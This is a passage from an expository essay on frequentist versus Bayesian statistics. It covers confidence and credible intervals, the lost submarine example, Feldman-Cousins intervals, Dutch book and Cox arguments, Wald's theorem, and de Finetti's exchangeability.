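Spanos has answered that a donor's infection is an event within a population, whereas frequentist hypotheses concern the mechanism that produces the data. That keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't help a doctor much. If ten of the hundred candidate treatments from earlier have a θ of 0.75 and the other ninety have a θ of 0.5, then after nine successes in twelve the probability that the new treatment is one of the ten is only 35%, even though the claim that it is better has a severity of 0.93. Mayo and Spanos would say that severity measures how well a study has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. That is a legitimate position, but somebody who has to choose a treatment also needs the claim's probability, when there is a sound basis for it.

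### Is it really prior-free?

An enthusiast and a sceptic would get the same p-value of 0.073. In that sense classical inference is free of priors, but it still requires judgement. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls it a misconception that frequentist practice is "prior-free", because planning a trial means assuming an effect size and, usually, a response rate or a variance. These figures come from earlier studies or clinical opinion. The calculation that gave 23 patients assumed θ was 0.75. If the doctors had expected 0.65, they would have needed about 70.

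A wrong guess of this kind is less serious than a wrong prior, though. It can make a study too small or too large, but it doesn't change the Type I error rate, or the p-value once the data are collected. The choice of threshold and of a one-sided or two-sided test does affect the conclusion. For example, nine successes would reject the null hypothesis in a one-sided test at a 10% threshold. But readers can see these choices and redo the calculation.

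The p-value's dependence on the model is harder to notice. The figure of 0.073 was calculated on the assumption that one patient's result doesn't affect another's. Suppose instead that the patients came from four clinics, three from each, and that something about each clinic made all its patients respond alike. Nine successes in twelve would then amount to three successes in four, and the p-value would be 5/16, or 0.31.

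Greenland argues that such assumptions are themselves priors. A statistician who leaves a term out of a model has in effect given it a prior with all its probability at zero, which no data can shift. A regression that only adds up the effects of ten patient characteristics leaves out 1,013 possible interactions between them. Nutrition studies commonly make the doubtful assumption that foods affect health only through the nutrients measured, and Greenland blames this for intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. He quotes the statistician George Box, who wrote in 1980 that traditional theory had allowed only "complete certainty or complete uncertainty". Leaving out the prior for θ therefore removes only one of the assumptions. Bayesian conclusions aren't necessarily safer, because Bayesians use the same models.

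A classical statistician can reply that assumptions about data can be checked. Matloff (2025), in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*, a record of an argument on X, says that data can test a frequentist's assumptions but not somebody's feelings. Matloff also asks which answer is correct if different priors give different answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl responded that science also relies on assumptions that nobody can test, and the biostatistician Frank Harrell said that verifying even a normal distribution takes a surprisingly large sample. Pearl and Harrell seem to be right about small studies. Data from twelve patients could reveal extreme dependence within clinics, but hardly mild dependence. Matloff also overstates the contrast, because data can conflict with a prior as well as with a model.

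A better classical answer is to design the experiment so that the assumption is true. Suppose a coin toss had decided, separately for each patient, which treatment came first. If the treatments were interchangeable, each patient would have done better in the same period whichever treatment came first, and the coin alone would have decided whether they received the new treatment in that period. The probability of nine or more successes would then be exactly 299/4096, however similar the patients in a clinic were. This is Fisher's idea of randomisation, which bases the probability on the coin tosses rather than on a belief about the patients. It covers only the hypothesis of no difference, so the power of the test and the confidence interval for θ still depend on the model.

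Randomisation also works only if people follow the random assignment. Neyman describes Whitetop, a five-year American experiment in seeding clouds from aircraft to produce rain, which its organisers had described as properly randomised. Rainfall was about 20% lower on seeded days, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. Neyman's group then found that less rain had already fallen on seeded days in the hours before the aircraft took off, in places 90 to 180 miles away and partly upwind, which seeding could not have caused. Neyman concluded that the randomisation had failed, and wondered whether crews had stayed on the ground when the morning reports warned of storms. He wanted the institutions that pay for such experiments to audit the randomisation as they audit the spending.

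## What does a 95% interval mean in each tradition?

Nine successes in twelve trials give a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for θ of 0.43 to 0.95 and, under a uniform prior, a 95% credible interval of 0.46 to 0.91. The intervals are similar, but the 95% refers to a different probability in each.

If L and U are the ends of the interval, a 95% confidence procedure satisfies

P(L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) | θ) ≥ 0.95, for every value of θ

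where X is the result of a study that hasn't happened yet. Here θ is fixed, and the ends of the interval vary from sample to sample. A 95% credible interval satisfies

P(L ≤ θ ≤ U | x) = 0.95

where x is the result that did happen. Now the ends are fixed, and the probability is about θ, so it depends on the prior.

Coverage and posterior probability can both be read off the table with a row for each θ and a column for each number of successes. To find the coverage at θ = 0.75, a classical statistician goes along that row and adds the probabilities of the results whose intervals contain 0.75. For the Clopper-Pearson method, these are six to twelve successes, and the total is 98.6%. A Bayesian goes down the column for nine successes and adds the posterior probabilities of the values of θ between 0.46 and 0.91.

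According to Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, one should be 95% sure before seeing the data that a 95% confidence interval will contain the parameter, but that belief may have to change afterwards. With a 95% credible interval, one should still be 95% sure after seeing both the data and the interval, provided that the prior expresses one's beliefs.

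### Choosing 95% of a posterior

Many different intervals contain 95% of the same posterior. The interval from 0.46 to 0.91 is equal-tailed, meaning that it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. The highest-density interval instead covers the 95% of the posterior where the curve is highest, which makes it the shortest 95% interval when the curve has a single peak. For the Beta(10, 4) posterior it runs from 0.49 to 0.93, further to the right than the equal-tailed interval because the curve's longer tail is on the left.

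The highest-density interval depends on the scale of measurement. If the doctors calculated it for the log-odds of success and converted it back to θ, they would get 0.45 to 0.90. The equal-tailed interval would stay the same, but an equal-tailed interval can leave out the most probable values. If all twelve patients had done better, the posterior would be highest at θ = 1, yet the equal-tailed interval would stop at 0.998. The highest-density interval would run from 0.79 to 1. When a posterior has two separate peaks, the highest-density set may consist of two separate intervals.

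With several parameters, the interval becomes a region. Suppose a trial estimates one success rate for men and another for women, and the two posteriors are independent. Each 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing its own rate, but the probability that both do is 0.95², or about 90%. A joint 95% region must therefore be larger. If both posteriors are normal, the highest-density region is an ellipse that extends 2.45 standard deviations from the centre along each axis, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. A confidence region must cover the true pair of rates in 95% of samples, whatever that pair is.

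The traditions also differ in how they handle parameters that a model needs but that are not of interest themselves, such as the variance when only the mean matters. A Bayesian averages over them. A classical statistician has to find a procedure whose coverage holds for all possible values of these parameters, which can be difficult.

### The lost submarine

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the inference that, because a method captures the true value 95% of the time, we can be 95% sure that a particular interval it produced contains that value. The paper illustrates the fallacy with an old example from the statistical literature.

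A 10-metre submersible is lost in deep water. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along its length, and the crew at the surface can drop only one line. Two bubbles rise from the vessel, each independently from a random point along its length, and the crew wants to use them to locate the hatch.

One possible answer is the interval between the bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the two come from opposite sides half the time. The interval therefore has 50% coverage, wherever the vessel is.

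Now suppose the bubbles are 9 metres apart. The hatch can't be more than 5 metres from either of them, so it must lie in the middle metre of the gap. The crew can be certain that this "50%" interval contains it, as they can whenever the gap is 5 metres or more.

Among all pairs of bubbles with a smaller gap of d metres, the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere within (10 − d)/2 metres of the hatch. The interval contains the hatch only if the midpoint is within d/2 metres of it, so the coverage for that gap is d/(10 − d). This is about 5% for bubbles 0.5 metres apart and 1% for bubbles 0.1 metres apart.

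The 50% is an average over all these cases. The gap is at least 5 metres a quarter of the time, and the interval then always contains the hatch. In the other three quarters of cases, it contains the hatch a third of the time on average, so the overall rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The interval is also narrowest when the bubbles give the least information about the hatch's position, so its width doesn't show how precise the estimate is.

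A Bayesian who starts with every location equally probable gets a posterior spread evenly over the stretch of 10 − d metres, where d is the distance between the bubbles. The middle half of that stretch is a 50% credible interval. It is 4.95 metres long when the bubbles are 0.1 metres apart and half a metre long when they are 9 metres apart. For any given distance between the bubbles, the interval contains the hatch in exactly 50% of repeated samples.

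Statisticians call a group of samples like "all pairs less than a metre apart" a relevant subset if the data show whether a sample belongs to it and the coverage within it differs from the stated figure. Fisher thought such subsets had to affect the conclusion. They also occur with Student's t interval, the standard interval for a mean when the variance is unknown. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, show that for any cutoff width, 95% t intervals wider than the cutoff contain the mean more than 95% of the time, and narrower ones less often than that.

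That problem is much milder than the one in the submarine example, though. The true standard deviation is unknown, and if it is large compared with the cutoff, nearly every interval counts as wide and the excess over 95% is negligible. For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the usual confidence interval is numerically the same as the credible interval under a flat prior, so reading one as the other does little harm unless there is real prior information. The submarine example shows that reading one as the other is not safe in general.

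### The classical replies

In 1937 Neyman asked whether one could say that a computed interval has a 95% probability of being right, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". His intervals, like his tests, were rules for behaviour. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a crew looking at two bubbles 10 centimetres apart judge the one interval they have.

A more useful reply is to condition on the relevant feature of the sample, which here is the gap between the bubbles. The size of the gap has the same distribution wherever the submersible is, so by itself it carries no information about the location, but it does show how precise the estimate will be. A classical statistician can therefore compare the observed bubbles only with other pairs that have the same gap, and require 50% coverage among those. The shortest interval that does this is the middle half of the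 possible stretch, which is the same interval the Bayesian gets, but it doesn't require a prior. This works very well here, but in many other problems no feature of the data serves this purpose as well, or several do and lead to different answers.

Another reply is that the interval between the bubbles is just a bad procedure. Coverage alone doesn't make a procedure good, since an interval that contained the whole ocean or nothing, depending on a coin toss, would also have 50% coverage. Classical statisticians therefore prefer procedures that exclude false values as often as possible. But the best procedure by that standard, ranking above the Bayesian interval, is the interval between the bubbles, cut down to the possible locations when the gap exceeds 5 metres. It still captures the hatch only 1% of the time when the gap is 0.1 metres. As Morey and colleagues point out, it also gives the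 same interval, from 1 to 1.5 metres, for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 as for bubbles at −3.5 and 6, although the second pair locates the hatch far more precisely.

In *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, Almudevar (2026) argues that the variety of intervals is an advantage, because the best one depends on what the crew wants it for. If they can drop only one line, they should aim at the midpoint of the bubbles whichever interval they prefer. If they can instead search a stretch of seabed, and want to succeed half of the time while searching as little as possible on average, the best policy is to search the whole possible stretch when the bubbles are at least 2.93 metres apart and not to search otherwise. If the length of the search matters only when it succeeds, the best policy is to search 1.46 metres on each side of the midpoint, leaving out impossible locations.

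| 50% confidence interval for the hatch | Average length | Coverage, gap of 0.1 m | Coverage, gap of 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the bubbles | 3.33 m | 1% | 100% |
| Between the bubbles, impossible locations removed | 2.50 m | 1% | 100% |
| Midpoint ± 1.46 m, impossible locations removed | 2.85 m | 30% | 100% |
| Least searching on average | 2.36 m | 0% | 100% |
| Middle half of the possible stretch | 3.33 m | 50% | 50% |

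Almudevar is right that nobody can choose between these without saying what the interval is for. But the policy with the least searching either always finds the hatch or never does, depending on the gap between the bubbles, so its 50% doesn't describe any particular rescue. It abandons the half of the crews whose bubbles happened to rise close together. Almudevar accepts that one might find this unsatisfactory, but says the policy's merit is no longer a mathematical question. If the purpose is to say how sure one should be about this hatch given these bubbles, only the last row of the table serves that purpose.

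### How often do credible intervals capture the truth?

One can also test credible intervals by the classical standard. If θ were drawn from the prior, 95% credible intervals would contain it exactly 95% of the time, averaged over the prior. At any one fixed value of θ, their coverage (how often they contain that value) can be higher or lower. The table gives this coverage for twelve patients, using equal-tailed 95% intervals under three priors. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a default prior with an effective sample size of one patient.

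| Prior | Coverage if θ = 0.5 | Coverage if θ = 0.75 | Coverage if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 96.1% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 96.1% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| Sceptical, Beta(10, 10) | over 99.9% | 64.9% | 0% |

The sceptical doctor's interval almost always contains θ if the treatments are equally good, but usually misses it if the new one is much better. If θ is 0.9, the interval never contains it, because even when all twelve patients do better, the posterior is Beta(22, 10) and its interval stops at 0.83. The sceptic would reply that a θ above 0.83 had a prior probability of only about 1 in 2,400, so the interval fails at values the prior made very unlikely. That is a fair defence if the prior is well founded. If it isn't, the sceptic's 95% intervals will repeatedly miss θ in trials of good treatments.

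The same calculation can be done simply for measurements, as in the blood-pressure example, where the prior for a drug's effect was centred on a fall of 4 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the trial's average had a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean gives the trial a weight of 0.8 and the prior a weight of 0.2. If the true fall is 10 points, 6 more than the prior's centre, the posterior mean will be too low by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points, on average. The 95% credible interval extends 1.75 points on each side of the posterior mean, which varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.8. The interval therefore contains the true fall in 76% of trials. If the prior had been centred on a rise of 20 points, with the same standard deviation, the average error would have been 6 points and the interval would almost never have contained the true fall.

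Default priors give much better coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) compared many intervals for a proportion and found that the Wald interval's coverage was erratic even in samples that textbooks considered large enough. For samples of up to 40, they recommended either the Wilson interval or the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval they chose on classical grounds. For nine successes in twelve, the Jeffreys interval runs from 0.47 to 0.92, close to Wilson's 0.47 to 0.91.

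The Jeffreys interval doesn't have 95% coverage for every θ. With twelve patients, its coverage drops to about 90% when θ is just above 0.991, because the interval then contains θ only if all twelve are successes. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids such drops by being wider. The choice between them depends on whether one wants 95% to be a guaranteed minimum or a rough average.

### A quantity that cannot be negative

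Some quantities, such as a particle's mass, can't be negative, but a noisy measurement of them can be. Suppose a measurement of mass is −1.8, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1. The usual 90% upper confidence limit is the measurement plus 1.28, which is −0.52. No possible mass is that low, so the confidence interval is empty.

The same thing happens with counts. Suppose a detector records 3 background events on average, plus any from the signal the physicists are looking for. If they observe no events, the 90% upper limit for the total average is 2.30, so the signal would have to be below −0.70. A signal can't be negative, so the interval is empty. The procedure still has 90% coverage because empty intervals are among the 10% that can miss, but a physicist who gets one knows that it has missed.

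Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, solved this within the classical theory. They kept Neyman's way of building an interval from tests but changed which results each test accepts. For each possible signal μ, they rank the possible counts n by the ratio

P(n | μ) / P(n | μ_best)

where μ_best is the signal that makes n most probable without being negative. They then accept counts in order of this ratio until their probabilities add up to at least 90%.

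With a background of 3 and a signal of 0.5, the probability of observing no events is only 0.03. The highest probability under any permitted signal is only 0.05, which occurs when the signal is 0. The ratio of the two is 0.61, which ranks high enough for the test to accept a count of zero. Every count has a ratio of 1 at its own best-fitting signal, so no count can give an empty interval. Observing no events now gives an interval from 0 to about 1 for the signal, and the measurement of −1.8 gives an interval from 0 to about 0.45 for the mass.

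Feldman and Cousins's method also prevents a mistake they call flip-flopping. Suppose a physicist plans to report only an upper limit if the measurement is below 3 standard deviations, and a two-sided interval otherwise. Each kind of interval has 90% coverage when used alone. But if the true value is 2 standard deviations, the reported interval lies entirely below it 10% of the time and entirely above it 5% of the time, so coverage is 85%. Feldman and Cousins's intervals change from one kind to the other automatically and keep their coverage. *Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (2007) reports that many experimenters adopted the method.

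Oddly, when no events are recorded, the Feldman-Cousins method gives a tighter upper limit on the signal to the experiment with the worse detector. The limit is about 2.4 with no expected background, but about 1 with an expected background of 3. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the signal gets 2.30 in both cases, because if nothing was recorded, there were no background events, however many were expected. Feldman and Cousins suggest that experimenters who observe less background than expected report an additional quantity to put the limit in context. They also think that scientists probably do and should use Bayesian reasoning to make decisions, but they prefer confidence intervals for publishing results objectively.

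Psychologists meet the same problem with ω², the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from differences between groups. This share can't be negative. Morey and colleagues describe an experiment with three groups of ten people whose averages happen to be unusually similar. A standard 68% confidence interval for ω² then runs from 0 to 0.01, which seems to show that the effect is almost exactly zero. Thirty people can't determine the effect that precisely, and a credible interval from the same data is much wider. If the averages were slightly more similar, the confidence interval would be empty.

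### How researchers read the intervals

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested whether psychologists understood confidence intervals. They described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and asked participants which of six statements followed logically from it. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false. They collected answers from 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. They analysed answers from 118 of the researchers.

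The first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements on average, the master students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Among the researchers, 59% accepted that there is a 95% probability that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and 58% accepted that if the experiment were repeated over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases. The second statement is wrong because the interval changes from one experiment to the next, while the true mean stays fixed. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six statements. Hoekstra and colleagues report that researchers who rated their statistical experience more highly did no better.

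Miller and Ulrich objected that "probability" has other common meanings, under which some of the statements are true. If 95% of such intervals capture the mean, they argued, one could reasonably say that a particular interval has a 95% probability of capturing it. Morey and colleagues replied that the choice of word makes no difference. They replaced "95% probable" with the nonsense phrase "95% bunky" and showed that the same interval still gets different degrees of bunkiness, depending on which group of intervals it is counted with.

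García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, objected more convincingly that the survey contained only false statements and had no "don't know" option, so it counted every guess of "true" as a misreading. Someone who guessed on all six statements would accept three on average. They repeated the survey with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid, adding two statements that they considered correct. The first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often. The master's students were more inclined to accept the correct ones, especially once the researchers removed answers that the students said they would rather not have given. Of the 144 asked about this, 18 would have preferred to leave all eight questions blank.

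This suggests that the original survey found more ignorance than firmly held misconceptions, at least among students. Ignorance is little excuse for the researchers, who use these intervals in their work and scored about the same as people who had never studied them. One of the two "correct" statements is also doubtful. It gave the claim that the mean is inside the professor's interval a 95% probability of being true, which is hard to distinguish from the fallacy itself.

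Later studies found similar results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, about twelve of which tested understanding of confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants. In the largest, with 1,479 scientists in China, over 90% accepted at least one false statement. Another common mistake is to expect 95% of repeated studies to have averages inside the original interval. The right figure is about 83%, because the original average and the repeated ones all vary by chance.

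Confidence intervals seem to prevent some errors. In Australian studies that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 39% of students took a non-significant test result to mean there was no effect, compared with 13% when they saw the result as an interval.

### Compatibility intervals

Greenland and others have proposed calling confidence intervals "compatibility intervals". The interval from 0.43 to 0.95 then contains the values of θ that fit the nine successes reasonably well, given the model, as judged by a test of each value. It does not assign a probability to θ. This reading accurately describes how the interval was made, and the new name avoids the word "confidence", which invites the fallacy.

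Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, treats compatibility as a matter of degree, which the p-value measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Rovetta warns against calling values inside the interval "compatible" and those outside "incompatible", since that only renames "not significant" and "significant". The paper also converts p-values into an equivalent number of heads in a row. The two-sided p-value for θ = 0.5 is 0.146, and its base-2 logarithm with the sign reversed is 2.8, so the twelve patients give slightly less information against equal treatments than three heads in a row give against a fair coin.

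The new name also makes sense of empty intervals. A measurement of −1.8 fits every possible mass badly, and an empty interval is one way to report that. But the new name does not fix a bad procedure. Two bubbles 10 centimetres apart fit every hatch location within 4.95 metres of their midpoint equally well, yet the interval between them leaves out nearly all of those locations.

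## Why use a prior at all, and which one?

A credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, needs a prior, so Bayesians have to justify using one. Their boldest answer is that a rational person must use a prior, because uncertainty about anything, including θ, must be represented by probabilities. Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and the physicist Richard Cox each argued for this.

### The Dutch book

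Ramsey and de Finetti measured belief by betting prices. Suppose a doctor values a ticket that pays $1 if the new treatment is better at 80 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it isn't at 30 cents, and will buy or sell at those prices. A bookmaker who sells the doctor both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1. If the doctor's prices were 80 and 10 cents, the bookmaker would buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the doctor avoids one here only if the two prices add up to $1.

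The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives similar bets against anyone who breaks the other rules of probability, for example by pricing a certainty below a dollar. It also describes a converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955: if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss. The argument needs this theorem because there would be little point in obeying the rules if a bookmaker could exploit the doctor anyway.

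The mere possibility of a sure loss proves little. The doctor can refuse to bet, and the philosopher Alan Hájek added that a bookmaker could take the wrong side by mistake and give the doctor a sure gain. The argument works better as a point about consistency. Someone who would pay 80 cents for one ticket and 30 cents for the other is making a mistake even if no bet takes place, because they value the tickets at $1.10 separately although the two together always pay exactly $1.

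This mistake isn't always unreasonable, though. The rules require a probability of 1 for every logical truth, including mathematical truths that nobody has yet proved, but a mathematician can sensibly be unsure about those.

More important for statistics, coherent beliefs can be badly wrong. A doctor who is certain that θ is 0.9, and prices every bet accordingly, can't be Dutch-booked. Someone who knew that θ was 0.5 could expect to win a lot of money from this doctor, but wouldn't be certain to.

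### Bets over time

The bets so far all happen at once, so they don't show that anyone should use Bayes' theorem when data arrive. That takes a further argument, which the philosopher David Lewis constructed. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a trial will succeed, and an 80% chance that the treatment is better if the trial succeeds. But the doctor plans to move only to 60% after a success. The bookmaker sells the doctor three tickets today:

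- for 40 cents, a dollar if the trial succeeds and the treatment is better;
- for 40 cents, 80 cents if the trial fails;
- for 10 cents, 20 cents if the trial succeeds.

Each price is fair by the doctor's own probabilities, and the doctor pays 90 cents in total. If the trial fails, the doctor collects 80 cents. If it succeeds, the doctor collects 20 cents and still holds a ticket that pays a dollar if the treatment is better. The bookmaker then buys this ticket back for 60 cents, which is what the doctor now thinks it is worth. The doctor receives 80 cents in either case, and so loses 10 cents.

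This trap requires the bookmaker to know the doctor's plan in advance. A doctor who has no plan and ends up at 60% has not accepted a set of bets that was bound to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Dmitri Gallow's result that a bookmaker can exploit even a doctor who follows Bayes' theorem if the things the doctor might learn overlap, so that more than one can be true. The case for updating by Bayes' theorem is therefore weaker than the case for coherent prices, although planning to depart from the theorem still looks like a mistake in an ordinary trial with a fixed list of possible results.

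### Savage and Cox

Savage started from choices instead of prices. His axioms require a person to rank all acts consistently and, when choosing between two acts, to ignore any state of the world in which both have the same outcome (the "sure-thing principle"). With some more technical axioms, he proved that such a person chooses as though maximising expected utility, using a single probability distribution over the states of the world and a utility for each outcome.

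Daniel Ellsberg published a challenge to these axioms in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture, and one ball is drawn. Many people would rather win a prize if the ball is red than if it is black, which suggests that they think black has a probability below 1/3. But they would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think it is above 1/3. No probability for black fits both choices. Savage's defenders call this an error that people should correct on reflection. But people who stand by their choices have an intelligible reason, since they know how many balls are red but not how many are black. A doctor might likewise treat a success rate based on a thousand patients differently from the same rate based on a hunch.

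Cox's theorem of 1946 uses neither bets nor preferences. It represents the plausibility of a statement by a number and assumes that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. It also assumes that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and that of A given B, through some function F. Three statements joined by "and" mean the same however one groups them, so F must satisfy

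F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

If this holds for all values in a continuous range, and F is well behaved, the numbers can be rescaled so that F becomes multiplication, and the other rules of probability follow.

With a finite set of statements, however, the equation has to hold only for the combinations that occur. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed a finite case that meets Cox's conditions, and even stronger ones, but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Assuming enough statements to fill the range densely rules out such cases. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern examined several sufficient sets of assumptions and judged all of them rather strong and arguably not natural. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) adds that no existing proof covers both a roll of two dice and the infinite spaces of functions that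 some Bayesian models use.

These gaps matter less than the assumption that a single number can represent how plausible something is. People who make Ellsberg's choices would reject that assumption.

### Wald's theorem

Wald reached Bayesian methods without mentioning belief. A decision rule gives an answer for each possible result of a study. Its risk at a given θ is its average loss, such as the squared error, over repeated samples. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. For example, estimating θ by the share of successes among all twelve patients has a risk of θ(1 − θ)/12. Using only the first six patients has a risk of θ(1 − θ)/6, so that rule is inadmissible.

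A Bayes rule minimises the risk averaged over a prior. Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules.

A plot shows why an admissible rule has the lowest average risk under some prior. Suppose θ can only be 0.5 or 0.75, and plot each rule as a point, with its risk at 0.5 on one axis and its risk at 0.75 on the other. Choosing between two rules at random gives any point on the line between them, so the possible points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this region, because otherwise another rule would reduce one risk without raising the other. For any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line through it that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights on the two values of θ for which this rule has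 the lowest average risk, and those weights are a prior.

The conditions matter when θ has infinitely many values. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) lists several for one version, including a convex loss and a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of possible decisions, and notes that Lucien Le Cam later removed some of the restrictions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains that Bayes rules alone are generally not enough in unbounded problems. For example, the average fall in blood pressure in a trial is an admissible estimate of a drug's effect, but it is the limit of posterior means as the prior's variance grows, not the posterior mean for any genuine prior. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes that a sensible decision maker should use only Bayesian rules, which is right only if those rules include such limits.

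The theorem excludes very little. For example, it doesn't exclude the useless rule that always estimates θ as 0.3, whatever happens to the patients. No rule dominates this one, because no other rule has zero risk when θ is 0.3. It is the Bayes rule for a prior that puts all its probability on 0.3.

One classical way to choose among admissible rules is the minimax criterion, which selects the rule with the lowest maximum risk. For k successes in twelve patients and squared error, the minimax estimate is (k + 1.73)/15.46, or 0.694 for nine successes. Its risk is 0.0125 at every θ, while that of the sample proportion reaches 0.0208. *A comment on Bayesian vs. frequentist statistical practice* points out that, under the same mild conditions, a minimax rule is also a Bayes rule for the "least favourable" prior, which here is Beta(1.73, 1.73). But the minimax rule is Bayesian only in form, because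 its prior changes with the sample size. For a hundred patients it would be Beta(5, 5), although nobody's opinion of a treatment should depend on how many patients the doctors plan to recruit.

### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, attacked the appeal to these theorems in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the forum LessWrong. He compares the Dutch book argument to stopping a trader who is about to run profitable code and insisting that he first check that no subset of the trades is sure to lose. He argues that Wald's theorem shows only that every local optimum is Bayesian. He says many local optima are horrible, and he wants a method for finding a good rule.

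His main example is betting on horses with advice from many people. The bettor starts by giving every adviser the same weight, divides each stake in proportion to the weights, and reduces the weights of those whose advice turns out badly. After T races with N advisers, the bettor's average result falls short of the best adviser's by at most an amount proportional to √(log N / T). If the best and worst possible results of a race differ by a dollar and there are a billion advisers, a standard version of the bound is about 10 cents a race after 1,000 races and 3 cents after 10,000. The bound requires no assumption about how the races are related, and it holds even if somebody fixes them to make the bettor lose.

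This guarantee is relative to the advisers. If they all predict badly, the bettor will do only about as well as the best of them, so choosing the advisers plays part of the role of a prior. Stucchio, in *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, also objects to the label, because a game against an opponent who controls every outcome has no unknown distribution to estimate and so belongs to game theory. Steinhardt himself notes that if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, the strategy with this kind of guarantee is ordinary Bayesian updating. The equal starting weights are then a uniform prior, justified by the worst-case guarantee rather than by belief.

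The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued the opposing case in *Beautiful Probability*, sees Bayes as a law rather than a tool. He argues that an approximate method works to the extent that it approximates the exact Bayesian calculation, much as the laws of thermodynamics limit real engines even though nobody can put a perfectly efficient one in a car. Ordinary linear regression, for instance, gives the most probable coefficients under normal errors and a flat prior. Adding a penalty on the squares of the coefficients corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero.

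Steinhardt challenged Yudkowsky with a problem in which only a few of many inputs affect the outcome. If 10 of 1,000 inputs matter, an exact Bayesian calculation has to consider about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, while a standard penalised regression very probably finds the right one quickly. Yudkowsky replied that this shows that one algorithm is better at finding an answer that Bayesian theory already defines. He would change his mind if he saw a case where the theory gives the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge.

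It is hard to see how any example could pass that test, because it assumes a well-calibrated prior, which is usually missing. Few classical statisticians would object to using such a prior. Somebody with twelve patients and no good prior still faces the problem Steinhardt complains about, that the theorems give a reason to have a prior but no way to choose one. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later essay on the same forum, adds that people who discover new statistical methods have generally looked for techniques that work, rather than for a Bayesian explanation of them.

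### Where θ comes from

De Finetti distrusted the idea of an unknown chance θ and found a way to do without it. Suppose the doctor has beliefs only about which patients will do better, and thinks the order of the patients is irrelevant. Then all sequences with the same number of "betters" must have the same probability, including the 220 sequences with nine "betters" in twelve patients. De Finetti called such beliefs exchangeable. Exchangeability doesn't imply independence, since after nine successes in twelve the doctor may well expect the thirteenth patient to do better too.

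De Finetti proved that if the sequence could continue forever and remain exchangeable, the doctor's probability for any particular sequence with k successes in n must have the form

P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where μ is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. This is exactly what a Bayesian gets from a parameter θ with prior μ. If the doctor thinks every count from zero to n equally probable, whatever n is, then μ is uniform. Each sequence with nine successes in twelve has a probability of 1/13 divided by 220, or 1/2,860.

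So θ is the share of successes that the doctor expects the sequence to settle towards, and the prior describes uncertainty about that share. The parameter need not be a hidden physical property. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that exchangeability expresses somebody's information and isn't a fact about the patients. Some Bayesians go further and treat parameters as a mere convenience. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) quotes Lindley's advice to concentrate on the Roman letters, which stand for things one can observe, and not on the Greek ones.

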